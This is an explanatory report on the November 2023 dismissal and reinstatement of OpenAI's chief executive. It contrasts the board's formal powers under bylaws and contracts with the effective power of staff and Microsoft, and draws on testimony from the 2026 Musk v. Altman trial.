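# Formal and effective authority in the November 2023 removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive

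## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and what are formal and effective authority?

OpenAI is the American AI developer that makes ChatGPT. Its founders, among them Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. The nonprofit later created a business that could take investors' money but remained under the nonprofit's legal control. By the autumn of 2023 investors valued that business at about $80 billion, and Microsoft was its most important outside backer. The nonprofit's six board members included Altman, the chief executive; Brockman, the president and board chair; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three held no job at the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a strategist at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research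 centre; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur.

On 17 November 2023 Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. Brockman resigned the same day. The directors named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive, and two days later replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined.

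### A right to decide and a decision that holds

The board had the right to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal lasted less than a week. Formal authority is the right to decide, given by law, bylaws or contract. Effective authority is the ability to make a decision hold in practice. Economists call a closely related idea "real authority".

Suppose a restaurant owner fires the head chef, as the contract allows. The cooks are loyal to the chef, and a rival restaurant across the street has room for all of them. If they leave, the dismissal is still valid, but the restaurant can't serve dinner, and the owner may well ask the chef to come back the next morning. The owner had formal authority over the chef's job. Although the chef's contract mentions neither the cooks nor the rival, effective authority over the job lay partly with each of them.

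Effective authority attaches to particular decisions, so the same owner may be able to change the menu or the opening hours without trouble. People can also have the power to undo a decision without the power to make one. The cooks can make the chef's dismissal too damaging to uphold, but they cannot sign a new contract with the chef. At OpenAI, staff and investors could press for Altman's return, but bringing him back still required the directors' agreement.

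Shortly after the reversal, *OpenAI, IZA, and The Limits of Formal Power*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, compared it with a case from the same week at IZA, a German nonprofit with a few dozen employees and a network of more than 2,000 outside researchers in labour economics. IZA had lost its main funder, so its board decided to merge with a smaller institute, briq, and chose briq's head, Armin Falk, to run the combined body instead of IZA's own well-liked head, Simon Jaeger. Hundreds of the outside researchers threatened to quit, and Falk withdrew. The threat succeeded even though it was much weaker than the one at OpenAI, since the researchers who made it were neither employees nor a majority. Two cases in which the board lost don't show how often boards lose, and most dismissals of chief executives hold. But the comparison makes it harder to attribute the OpenAI result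 entirely to the peculiarities of a rich AI company.

### What an organisational chart leaves out

An organisational chart shows little of this. It records who reports to whom and, in the version lawyers draw, legal control, meaning which body owns which company and who appoints the directors. For OpenAI in 2023, such a chart had the nonprofit's board at the top, the business below it, and Microsoft to one side with a minority stake and no board seat.

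The chart was accurate, but it did not show OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft. OpenAI needed enormous amounts of computing, and part of Microsoft's investment came as computing credits. The chart also did not show how information reached the three directors who did not work at the company, or how quickly a researcher who disliked the board's decision could find an equally good job elsewhere.

One way to find the missing parts is to follow a single decision through its control chain, the sequence of people and bodies that make the decision and carry it out. When a board dismisses a chief executive, the chain starts with the directors' vote. Someone must then take the vacant job, managers must accept that person's instructions, the staff must keep working, and the firms that supply money and computing must continue to supply them. At OpenAI, the chain broke in the later links. The board got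 through the vote without difficulty and found two successors in three days, although the first of them, by press accounts, was soon planning to rehire Altman.

Safety engineers use a diagram called a safety control structure, which shows who directs whom, as an organisational chart does, and also what information comes back. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed the approach for systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, where an accident can happen even though every component works as designed. A controller is a person, body or device that directs something else. A control action is an instruction or decision the controller uses to do this, and feedback is the information it receives about what is happening below. On a railway, the signaller is a controller, a red signal is a control action, and a track sensor provides feedback by registering whether the train has stopped. The diagram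 can also include the managers who set the signaller's working hours and, above them, the regulator that licenses the railway.

In a diagram of this kind for OpenAI in 2023, the board stands directly above the chief executive. Its control actions include appointing and dismissing him, and much of its feedback consists of what he and his managers report. The board's stated reason for dismissing Altman concerned this feedback. Toner said in 2024 that he had, among other things, given the directors inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes the company had. How serious this was remains in dispute. An investigation by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal". The directors believed they could not trust their feedback and responded with their strongest control action, but they could not make the dismissal last.

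A safety control structure can still mislead if its "can dismiss" arrow is based only on a bylaw. The arrow then shows only formal authority, so on this point the diagram is no better than the chart it was meant to improve on.

### Why the chief executive's job matters for safety

An assessment of an AI developer's safety should cover who can stop a model's release and who can dismiss the chief executive, because the first power can depend on the second. Suppose a company has promised to hold back any model that fails its safety tests. The promise is only worth something if somebody can enforce it when doing so is expensive. The chief executive ordinarily controls budgets, launch dates and promotions, so the board would normally have to stop a release through the chief executive. If the chief executive resists, the board's last resort is to appoint a different one. If the board cannot make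 a dismissal last, it can stop a release only with the chief executive's consent.

However, employees who would resign over the loss of a leader might accept a three-month delay to a product, and so might investors. The failed dismissal is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the board lacked the power to stop a release in 2023.

Altman testified in 2026 that OpenAI's founders started the organisation partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that surpasses human abilities. A board with the right to remove the chief executive looks like a natural safeguard against one-person control, so it matters how much power that right gave the board in practice.

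On 16 November 2023, a reader with OpenAI's chart and bylaws could have worked out that a majority of the directors could remove Altman with immediate effect, without the consent of Microsoft, the other investors or the staff. The directors did so the next day. But nothing on the chart indicated that Altman would return within five days, or that three of the four directors who had voted against him would leave the board.

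It is harder to say whether other information, available on 16 November but absent from the chart, would have pointed to that outcome. If so, a board or regulator could use a better chart to see the risk of a crisis in advance. But if the outcome depended on mistakes and accidents during those five days, even a very good chart might not have helped much.

### The evidence, and what the court did not decide

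OpenAI's own statements are the least detailed evidence. Its 17 November announcement gave a reason for the dismissal but no examples. OpenAI published WilmerHale's conclusion without a supporting written report.

The press reports from November 2023 are much more detailed, but journalists relied heavily on unnamed people, some of whom were negotiating at the time and wanted the coverage to help them. The Verge reported on 18 November that the directors had agreed in principle to resign, but the next day they appointed Shear instead. It is not clear from the report alone whether the source was wrong or a deal fell apart.

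The lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* made sworn testimony and internal documents available. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He alleged that they had turned a charity, to which he had given $38 million, into a vehicle for private gain. His court filings in 2024 included emails among the founders, and his lawyers disclosed more case files in November 2025. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, for three weeks in April and May 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted hundreds of pieces of evidence. Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified, and jurors also heard from Toner and McCauley about the decision to dismiss Altman.

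This record is probably the best evidence on the episode. The witnesses spoke under oath, opposing lawyers could question them, and messages from the time do not depend on anyone's memory. But the parties built the record to win a lawsuit, and Musk's side chose many of the exhibits. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that his lawyers presented hours of testimony about the dismissal and the return. Their lead counsel, Steven Molo, said that the events called into question Altman's integrity and his commitment to OpenAI's mission. The record is therefore likely to contain more about why the directors distrusted Altman than about why they gave way. OpenAI's lawyers could present their own evidence, but they were also trying to win, and much of their case concerned Musk's motives. Some witnesses also had a great deal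 at stake. Brockman, for example, disclosed during the trial that his share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

The trial also ended without a finding about who controlled the company. Only two of the 26 claims in Musk's November 2024 complaint went to trial, Fortune (2026) reported. They were breach of charitable trust, which means misusing assets that a donor gave for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had brought both claims too late, and they did not go past the first question on the verdict form. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk's claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed because it depended on the main claim, as Local News Matters explained.

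The lawyers disagreed about how much this meant. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, insisted that the decision was "a substantive one" because it showed that Musk had held his claims back to use against a competitor. Molo replied that there was no finding on breach of charitable trust. The jurors had to decide when the time limit for suing began to run. OpenAI argued that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit business dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The lawyers' disagreement hardly matters for the question of control, because neither side's dates depend on whether the board could make a dismissal last.

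A verdict on the merits would probably also have left open who controlled OpenAI in November 2023, since the claims concerned the purpose of Musk's gifts and what the defendants did with them. The judge's pretrial ruling did not settle anything either. She refused to throw out the charitable trust claim but called the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. So no court has ruled on who had control or said which witnesses' accounts of those five days are true.

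After the verdict, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. It is unclear whether he has done so. His claims that OpenAI and Microsoft broke antitrust law also remained open in the trial court. On 10 July 2026, Swift and Wilts reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that he had won an order that could lead to a hearing of those claims, although the judge had been sceptical of them. A losing party in federal court must usually wait for a decision on all the claims before appealing, so the antitrust dispute may be delaying an appeal. If Musk does appeal and wins, the charity claims will probably be reconsidered.

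## Who held which powers on paper before the dismissal?

In November 2023, only the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could elect or replace members of its board. The nonprofit controlled the business through a subsidiary. Investors and staff had claims on the profits of the business but no vote on who sat on the board, whereas shareholders in an ordinary company elect the directors and can usually replace them.

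### The companies on the chart

The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was at the top of OpenAI's corporate structure. Its founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 without any shares, so nobody could buy it. It managed the business through a wholly owned company, OpenAI GP LLC. OpenAI set up the business in 2019 as a limited partnership, in which a general partner (the "GP" in the company's name) runs the operation and limited partners share in the profits. In 2023 OpenAI replaced the partnership with limited liability companies, but OpenAI GP remained in charge.

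Investors in OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company, could earn only up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap was high, and in July 2019 Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", according to emails from the court record that GeekWire published. OpenAI OpCo, LLC, the operating company below OpenAI Global, developed the models and employed the staff.

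The chart also had a holding company. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* says it pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, employees and investors, and was the majority owner of the capped-profit company. Microsoft had a minority economic interest in the capped-profit company. Fortune (2023) saw a map from late 2022 that instead showed Microsoft as one of the holding company's owners. The 2023 reorganisation probably explains the difference. In both versions, Microsoft's stake was in the business, not the nonprofit.

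OpenAI had separated control of the business from ownership of its profits, which usually go together. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI GP, which controlled the business, and this control did not depend on how much of the business the nonprofit owned. Newsday (2023) described the nonprofit as the company's "controlling shareholder", which is right about the control but could suggest that it came from owning shares.

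The best account of the contracts comes from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigated OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft after Altman's return. Its *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) reports that an agreement of January 2023 gave OpenAI GP control of the strategic direction, management and day-to-day operation of the business. The nonprofit's directors could remove Altman from their board under the nonprofit's bylaws, and from the business because they controlled OpenAI GP.

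### Four votes out of six

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit submitted to California's attorney general when it registered as a charity, includes a version of its bylaws that took effect on 4 January 2016. Under these bylaws, the directors were the nonprofit's only "members", and they stopped being members when they left the board. Unlike many nonprofits, OpenAI had no wider group of members, such as a club's subscribers, who could vote the directors out.

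The distinction still mattered because only the members could elect or remove directors, set the number of directors and amend the bylaws. They could remove a director with or without cause, and could do so without a meeting or notice if a majority of all the members signed a written consent.

The rules for the board itself were stricter. A special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, and without a meeting the board could act only if every director consented in writing. The board ordinarily decided whether to dismiss an officer, such as the chief executive. Altman was very unlikely to consent to his own dismissal. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, reported that Brockman wrote afterwards that he had not known about the meeting.

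However, the bylaws allowed the four directors to do it in two steps. First, acting as members, they could sign a consent removing Altman and Brockman from the board. The four remaining directors, who all agreed, could then dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. There is no public proof that they acted in exactly this order, but it fits the other evidence. They removed Brockman from the board that day, and Piedmont Exedra (2026), reporting on Sutskever's testimony, gave the vote to dismiss Altman as 4-0, not 4-2.

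A majority of the six directors was four, so the three outside directors needed one of the three who worked at OpenAI, and Sutskever joined them. Those four would not have been a majority at the beginning of 2023, when the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left in March, as Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* recounts. The investor Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd also left before the autumn. Directors who had left over the previous few years often cited conflicts of interest, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*.

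The four would have needed a fifth vote on a board of nine or eight, since four votes out of eight are only a tie, but they would have had a majority on a board of seven. So at least two of the three departures were necessary, assuming that none of the people who left would have voted against Altman.

The removals also left a board of four, on which three votes were a majority. When Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could still have outvoted him at a meeting held with proper notice. They could also have filled the empty seats with people who agreed with them. The bylaws did not require them to take Altman back.

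These calculations use the 2016 text, which the members had probably amended by 2023, since it allowed no more than seven directors. The majority rule seems to have survived. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, found that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025. This secondhand summary is fairly weak evidence by itself, but OpenAI also treats the removal as valid. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, states without qualification that the board had removed Altman as a director and as chief executive.

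Under the 2015 certificate of incorporation, the nonprofit has no members, but its bylaws make every director a member. Unless the nonprofit had corrected this inconsistency by 2023, Altman could perhaps have argued that the written consent was defective and that the four directors needed to hold a meeting. They would presumably have won the vote four to two, so the most he could have gained in law was two days' warning, though that might have helped him a lot.

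### The duty to the mission and the warning to investors

OpenAI's directors were obliged to serve the nonprofit's charitable purpose. Directors of an ordinary company owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and a decision that could destroy most of the company's value would be hard to reconcile with those duties. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation dedicated the nonprofit's property to charitable purposes and ruled out private gain. The nonprofit's original purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's later plans to restructure, quotes a newer version: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

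OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, said the company's "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act for someone else's benefit. Humanity can't sue a board of directors, so enforcement fell mainly to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. The directors' powers under the Charter were so broad that, less than two months before the dismissal, a Platformer journalist asked Toner how she thought about being able to halt OpenAI's work on AGI.

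OpenAI warned its investors about this arrangement. When it announced the capped-profit company in 2019, it said that its paperwork for employees and investors began with a notice in a large purple box. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a company through which staff held their interests, has such a notice on its first page. According to the notice, the duty to the mission takes precedence over any obligation to generate a profit, the company "may never make a profit", and it may put all its cash back into research without owing its members anything. An investor who lost money because of Altman's dismissal would probably have had a weak case against the directors.

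The 2019 rules also let only a minority of directors hold financial stakes in the business at any one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. Fortune reported in 2023 that directors could have no financial interest, but the stake that Brockman disclosed at the 2026 trial fits OpenAI's account of the rules better.

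### What Microsoft could block

The public chart did not show Microsoft's approval rights, which are contractual powers to block listed decisions without a board seat. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, made public through Musk's lawsuit, described approval rights over "Major Decisions". These included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution, according to GeekWire.

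A major decision required the approval of a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft's $1 billion was about 85% of the total, which implies that all the other partners together had put in less than $200 million. Microsoft could therefore give the required approval by itself, or veto a major decision by withholding it.

These terms may have changed by November 2023, because Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the 2019 agreements in March 2021 and again in January 2023. According to the CMA, the 2023 agreement let members of the business vote only on matters related to typical protections for financial investors. The CMA removed the details from its published decision because they were commercially confidential.

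Even so, the veto itself probably remained in force. Investors commonly ask for vetoes over mergers and changes of structure, so such rights would fit the CMA's description. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on corporate deals, also testified that Microsoft's approval rights over major decisions covered OpenAI's 2025 conversion into a public benefit corporation. GeekWire attributes that power to the 2019 agreement, but later agreements may have carried it forward, which would explain both accounts. It is not public whether the veto still depended on Microsoft's share of contributions in 2023.

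The approval rights almost certainly did not cover the dismissal of the chief executive. Replacing him did not change the company's structure or merge it with another company, and the 2023 agreement left management to OpenAI GP. Microsoft could not appoint directors to the nonprofit, OpenAI GP or the business, and Wetter testified that it had "zero voting rights". The directors gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice and did not ask for its consent. The CMA had access to the contracts and did not suggest that this breached them. Some doubt remains because GeekWire's list of major decisions may be incomplete, and because Nadella testified to a right to take part in "major decisions" affecting how OpenAI commercialised its technology, which a change of chief executive could affect.

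The directors could dismiss Altman without Microsoft's approval, but the veto could still have limited their options if the business collapsed afterwards. They would probably have needed Microsoft's approval to dissolve OpenAI or merge it with another developer.

Microsoft could also have appointed a director of the nonprofit under the 2019 and 2021 agreements, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements no longer included that right. A director from Microsoft might have heard about the plan or talked one of the four out of it. But that director's vote could not have blocked the plan, because four votes would still have been a majority of seven. The 2016 bylaws also allowed the four to sign a consent without first notifying the other directors.

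### Technology, computing and the AGI clause

Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, but OpenAI kept identical rights, so only the two companies could build businesses on it, subject to some restrictions. Initially Microsoft alone was responsible for commercialising the partnership's output, and OpenAI gained permission to do so in 2021. One public sign of the arrangement was Microsoft's exclusive licence in 2020 to GPT-3, an early language model. Microsoft's lawyer raised that licence at the trial, GeekWire reported.

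Nadella testified that Microsoft also received know-how and the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra. The licence did not depend on who ran OpenAI, so Microsoft would presumably have kept its rights to the existing models even if relations with a new chief executive had gone badly.

OpenAI's computing contracts with Microsoft required it to buy supercomputer capacity from Microsoft, use Microsoft as its only supplier of other computing, and host all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The 2023 version of the agreement ran for about eight years. Under these terms, OpenAI couldn't move its work to Amazon or Google if it fell out with Microsoft.

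The agreement also required Microsoft to build and deliver a series of supercomputers for OpenAI, so it is doubtful that Microsoft had the power on paper to withhold computing, which Confino called its "trump card". Whether Microsoft could lawfully have cut off or slowed the supply depends on terms that are still confidential.

The agreements also favoured the nonprofit in one respect, because they excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence. OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The nonprofit's board had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached that point, so a few directors without shares could in principle have cut Microsoft off from future models. But the clause was of little use in November 2023 unless they were willing to announce that OpenAI's systems already met the definition, which Microsoft would surely have contested.

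### What staff were free to do

OpenAI's staff had no formal say in who ran the company, but they could leave. Since the nineteenth century, California has refused to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, a rule now in section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code. An OpenAI researcher in San Francisco could resign and start work at Google the next day. Trade secret law limited what the researcher could take, but this was probably less of an obstacle at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology.

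Leaving OpenAI could still be expensive for employees. Under the Aestas agreement, a quarter of an employee's units vested, or became earned, after one year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. The company could require people who left OpenAI to withdraw, in which case they lost their unvested units. They also lost their vested units if they did not sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days. Staff could not sell their units without the company's consent. They were free to threaten a walkout, but many had a financial reason not to carry it out unless a new employer made up the loss.

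Outsiders could read only some of the documents behind these powers in 2023.

| Holder | Power | Document | Public in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the nonprofit's directors, acting as members | Remove a director without cause, notice or a meeting | Bylaws of January 2016 | Yes |
| Nonprofit's board | Dismiss the nonprofit's officers | Bylaws of January 2016 | Yes |
| Nonprofit, through OpenAI GP | Manage the business, including the choice of chief executive | Company agreement of January 2023 | In outline |
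| Nonprofit's board | Put the mission ahead of profit | Charter; notices to investors and staff | Yes |
| Nonprofit's board | Decide when OpenAI has reached AGI, which Microsoft's licence excludes | Agreements with Microsoft | In outline |
| Microsoft | Block mergers, dissolution and changes of structure | Partnership agreement described in the June 2019 memo; probably also the 2023 agreement | No |
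| Microsoft | Appoint a director of the nonprofit (unused, and gone by November 2023) | 2019 and 2021 agreements | No |
| Microsoft | Use and sell products based on OpenAI's technology | Development and commercialisation agreement of January 2023 | In outline |
| Microsoft | Act as exclusive supplier of computing | Development and commercialisation agreement of January 2023 | In outline |
| Staff | Leave for a competitor | California Business and Professions Code, section 16600 | Yes |
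| Aestas, LLC | Refuse sales of staff units; cancel the units of leavers who sign no release | Aestas agreement of April 2023 | No |

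## How did the decision come to be reversed in five days?

On Thursday 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed the document that dismissed Altman. They told him at noon the next day, California time. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that he would return. The directors reversed the decision themselves, after nearly all of the staff had threatened to leave. No court, regulator or investor overruled them.

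### The vote and Murati's notice

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025, he said he had not planned it earlier because "it didn't seem feasible". He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures of 2023 created that majority. So he timed the removal according to the votes on the board. He seems to have thought much less about the staff, whom he had not expected "to feel strongly either way".

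Field reported in May 2026, in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, that on 16 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed the document ending Altman's employment and naming Murati interim chief executive.

Fortune (2023) reported that the directors removed Brockman from the board shortly after they fired Altman. This order is slightly puzzling, because under the 2016 bylaws the four directors could dismiss Altman without a meeting only after both men had left the board. The four may have signed all the paperwork on 16 November and set it to take effect the next day, which Delaware law allows. In that case, Fortune's order would be the order in which the two men heard the news. Neither man challenged the removals in court, so no judge has had to examine the paperwork.

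The directors told Murati that night, which gave her less than 24 hours to prepare, according to court filings that GeekWire read. They had some reason to expect her support, because most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo about Altman to the outside directors had come from her. The board had the power to appoint her, and she took the job, but she had not promised to defend the dismissal and did not defend it.

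Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" after the announcement and did not want to tell her team how much her own complaints had influenced the directors. By Toner's account, Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought that the staff would take their lead from Murati, but that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner had an interest in spreading the blame. Murati testified that her concerns about Altman were "completely management related", so she may have wanted him to manage better without wanting the board to fire him.

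### The announcement and the first resignations

The directors dismissed Altman in a video call at noon on Friday. Murati had phoned Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes earlier. GeekWire reports that OpenAI published its statement immediately after the dismissal, while other accounts put it up to half an hour later. During that half hour, Sutskever told Brockman about the dismissal in a separate call.

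The four had acted as members to change the board and as directors to change the chief executive, and both changes took effect on Friday. From then on, Altman could not sign contracts for OpenAI or give its staff instructions they had to follow.

The directors had hoped to keep Brockman. They announced that he would step down as chair but stay in his job and report to the chief executive. At a staff meeting at 2pm, Sutskever rejected the suggestion that the chief executive's removal was a coup and told employees that the board was "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit".

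Fortune reported that Brockman resigned promptly after hearing the news, while GeekWire reported that he resigned some hours later. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers, including Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, had also resigned by Friday night. They didn't need anyone's permission to resign, so their resignations took effect just as the dismissal had.

OpenAI could have kept operating after losing a handful of its roughly 770 people, although losing the head of research was serious. The larger danger was that others would follow. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. He was passing on what he had heard, probably from people who wanted Altman back, and the directors could still reasonably have doubted the claim at that point.

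### The first talks about a return

Early on Saturday 18 November, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the dismissal was due to a "breakdown in communication" and not "malfeasance" (quoted in the briefings in The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*). The memo had no legal effect, but it must have made the directors' position harder. They had given the staff no examples of what Altman had done, and a senior manager had now ruled out the kind of wrongdoing that might have persuaded people to accept his removal.

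Talks about bringing Altman back began almost at once. When Nadella texted him at 7:42 on Saturday morning to ask if he was free, Altman replied that he was on a board call. Nadella answered "Good", which suggests that he took this to mean OpenAI's board, though Altman also sat on other companies' boards. If Nadella was right, the directors were talking to Altman less than 20 hours after they dismissed him. By that afternoon, The Information was reporting that investors were trying to get him reinstated.

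Altman no longer held any office at OpenAI, and the investors had no vote on who should hold one, so he and the investors could only try to persuade the directors. According to press accounts, Altman worked from his house in San Francisco with lawyers, former colleagues and friends such as Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. He repeatedly insisted that every director who had supported his removal should resign.

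The Verge's report on Saturday that the directors had agreed in principle to resign now looks more credible than it did in 2023. On Sunday, Altman asked Murati why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back" if they were so sure of their decision. When Murati told Scott on Monday that they were close to getting the board to resign, he replied, "For real this time?" Both messages come from Altman's side, and the directors may have meant only that they were willing to discuss his return. But both men were writing privately, and their messages suggest a deal that failed more than a story invented for the press.

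### The approach to Anthropic

During the same weekend, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, a competing AI developer founded by Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI leaders. The most detailed account comes from Sutskever's deposition. He placed the discussions on Saturday or possibly Sunday, and was sure they did not take place on Monday.

Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors on a call about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever could not say what the obstacles were. The discussions were "extremely" brief.

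Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea of a merger. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that Toner was probably the most supportive. His memory of who favoured the merger may be less reliable than his memory of the calls, since he opposed it and was speaking almost two years later. He was also answering questions from Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, who had just asked him about Toner's indirect connections to Anthropic and about an article in which Toner had praised the company. Eddy may have wanted to suggest that Toner had a motive other than Altman's conduct.

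Press reports from November 2023 said that the board approached Dario Amodei and he refused to negotiate, but according to Sutskever, Anthropic was interested and saw difficulties. In both accounts, the directors had no deal by the time they chose another chief executive.

The directors probably could not have completed a merger with Anthropic anyway. They controlled the business, so they were free to negotiate, and they could have made Dario Amodei chief executive without asking anyone outside the board. But Microsoft probably still had its veto over mergers, and it would have had a strong reason to use it, because its competitors Google and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic.

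The talks therefore had no legal effect, but they suggest that the directors understood by Saturday or Sunday that they needed more than a replacement for Altman. Anthropic had its own researchers and managers, so a merger might have provided people to continue OpenAI's work if many of its staff left.

### Murati's texts and Shear's appointment

On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The directors now faced opposition from Murati, whom they had appointed interim chief executive two days earlier. *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported that she planned to rehire both men, and Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported that she wanted them back in different roles.

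She may have gone beyond planning and rehired Altman. In one of 78 texts they exchanged over 14 hours, he asked whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes. An interim chief executive can normally hire people, so she may have had the power to give Altman a job, but only the board could make him chief executive. There is no sign that he did any work under this arrangement, and the directors could cancel it by replacing her.

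The texts also show that the directors disagreed on how to proceed. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", apparently meaning a new set of directors. Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that his proposal did not work and that they needed to prepare a "plan b". So D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, was already looking for a compromise before the staff letter became public.

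Altman was waiting outside the directors' meeting, and asked Murati whether it was going well or badly. She replied, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." He asked to join, but she told him the directors did not want him there. He offered to walk away if that would help, and worried that the directors were preparing to sue him. Murati said they had taken her through all their reasons and wanted a new chief executive, a "rando twitch guy", in place that night.

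Field gives the time of this exchange as about 2:30am on Monday. That cannot be California time, because in the texts Shear had not yet been appointed, and Robison's article on his appointment went online at 8:55pm on Sunday in California. The times are probably in UTC, which is eight hours ahead of California in winter. That would put the exchange at about 6:30pm on Sunday and most of the 78 texts earlier the same day.

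According to press accounts, the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, had both turned the directors down. Shear accepted the job, and Toner announced his appointment to staff on Slack. In a statement that day, the directors called Altman's dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Murati told Nadella that she was not putting her name on a statement, which seems to have been this one.

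By now the board had dismissed Altman, appointed Murati and replaced her with Shear, and all three decisions were legally valid. But neither successor could keep the staff working without Altman, which was what the directors most needed. Murati had the staff's confidence and used her position to try to bring Altman back. Shear was willing to do the job, but he came from outside, and dozens of employees announced their resignations in response to his appointment.

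It is not entirely clear how far the directors forced Murati out. In the letter that followed, the staff complained that the board had replaced her "against the best interests of the company". Toner's testimony suggests that Murati was reluctant to stay unless the directors did more to justify Altman's dismissal. Perhaps both accounts are right. She may have been unwilling to serve on the directors' terms, and they could hardly leave someone in charge who was trying to undo their decision.

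### The staff letter and Sutskever's change of side

Later on Sunday night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. Several reports on Monday described Altman as already hired, but GeekWire reported that the papers for a subsidiary were ready to file on Monday morning, which fits an offer better than a completed appointment. Altman kept negotiating to return to OpenAI.

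On Monday 20 November, most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter to the board. They wrote that they might leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary, and would do so "imminently" unless all the current directors resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. They also asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Taylor and the former director Will Hurd.

The usual count is 745 signatures out of about 770 employees, or 97%. Field gives more than 750. People kept signing for some time, so the two figures may come from different points in time. The exact number would not have mattered much to the directors, who could not have run the company with the remaining 20 or 25 people.

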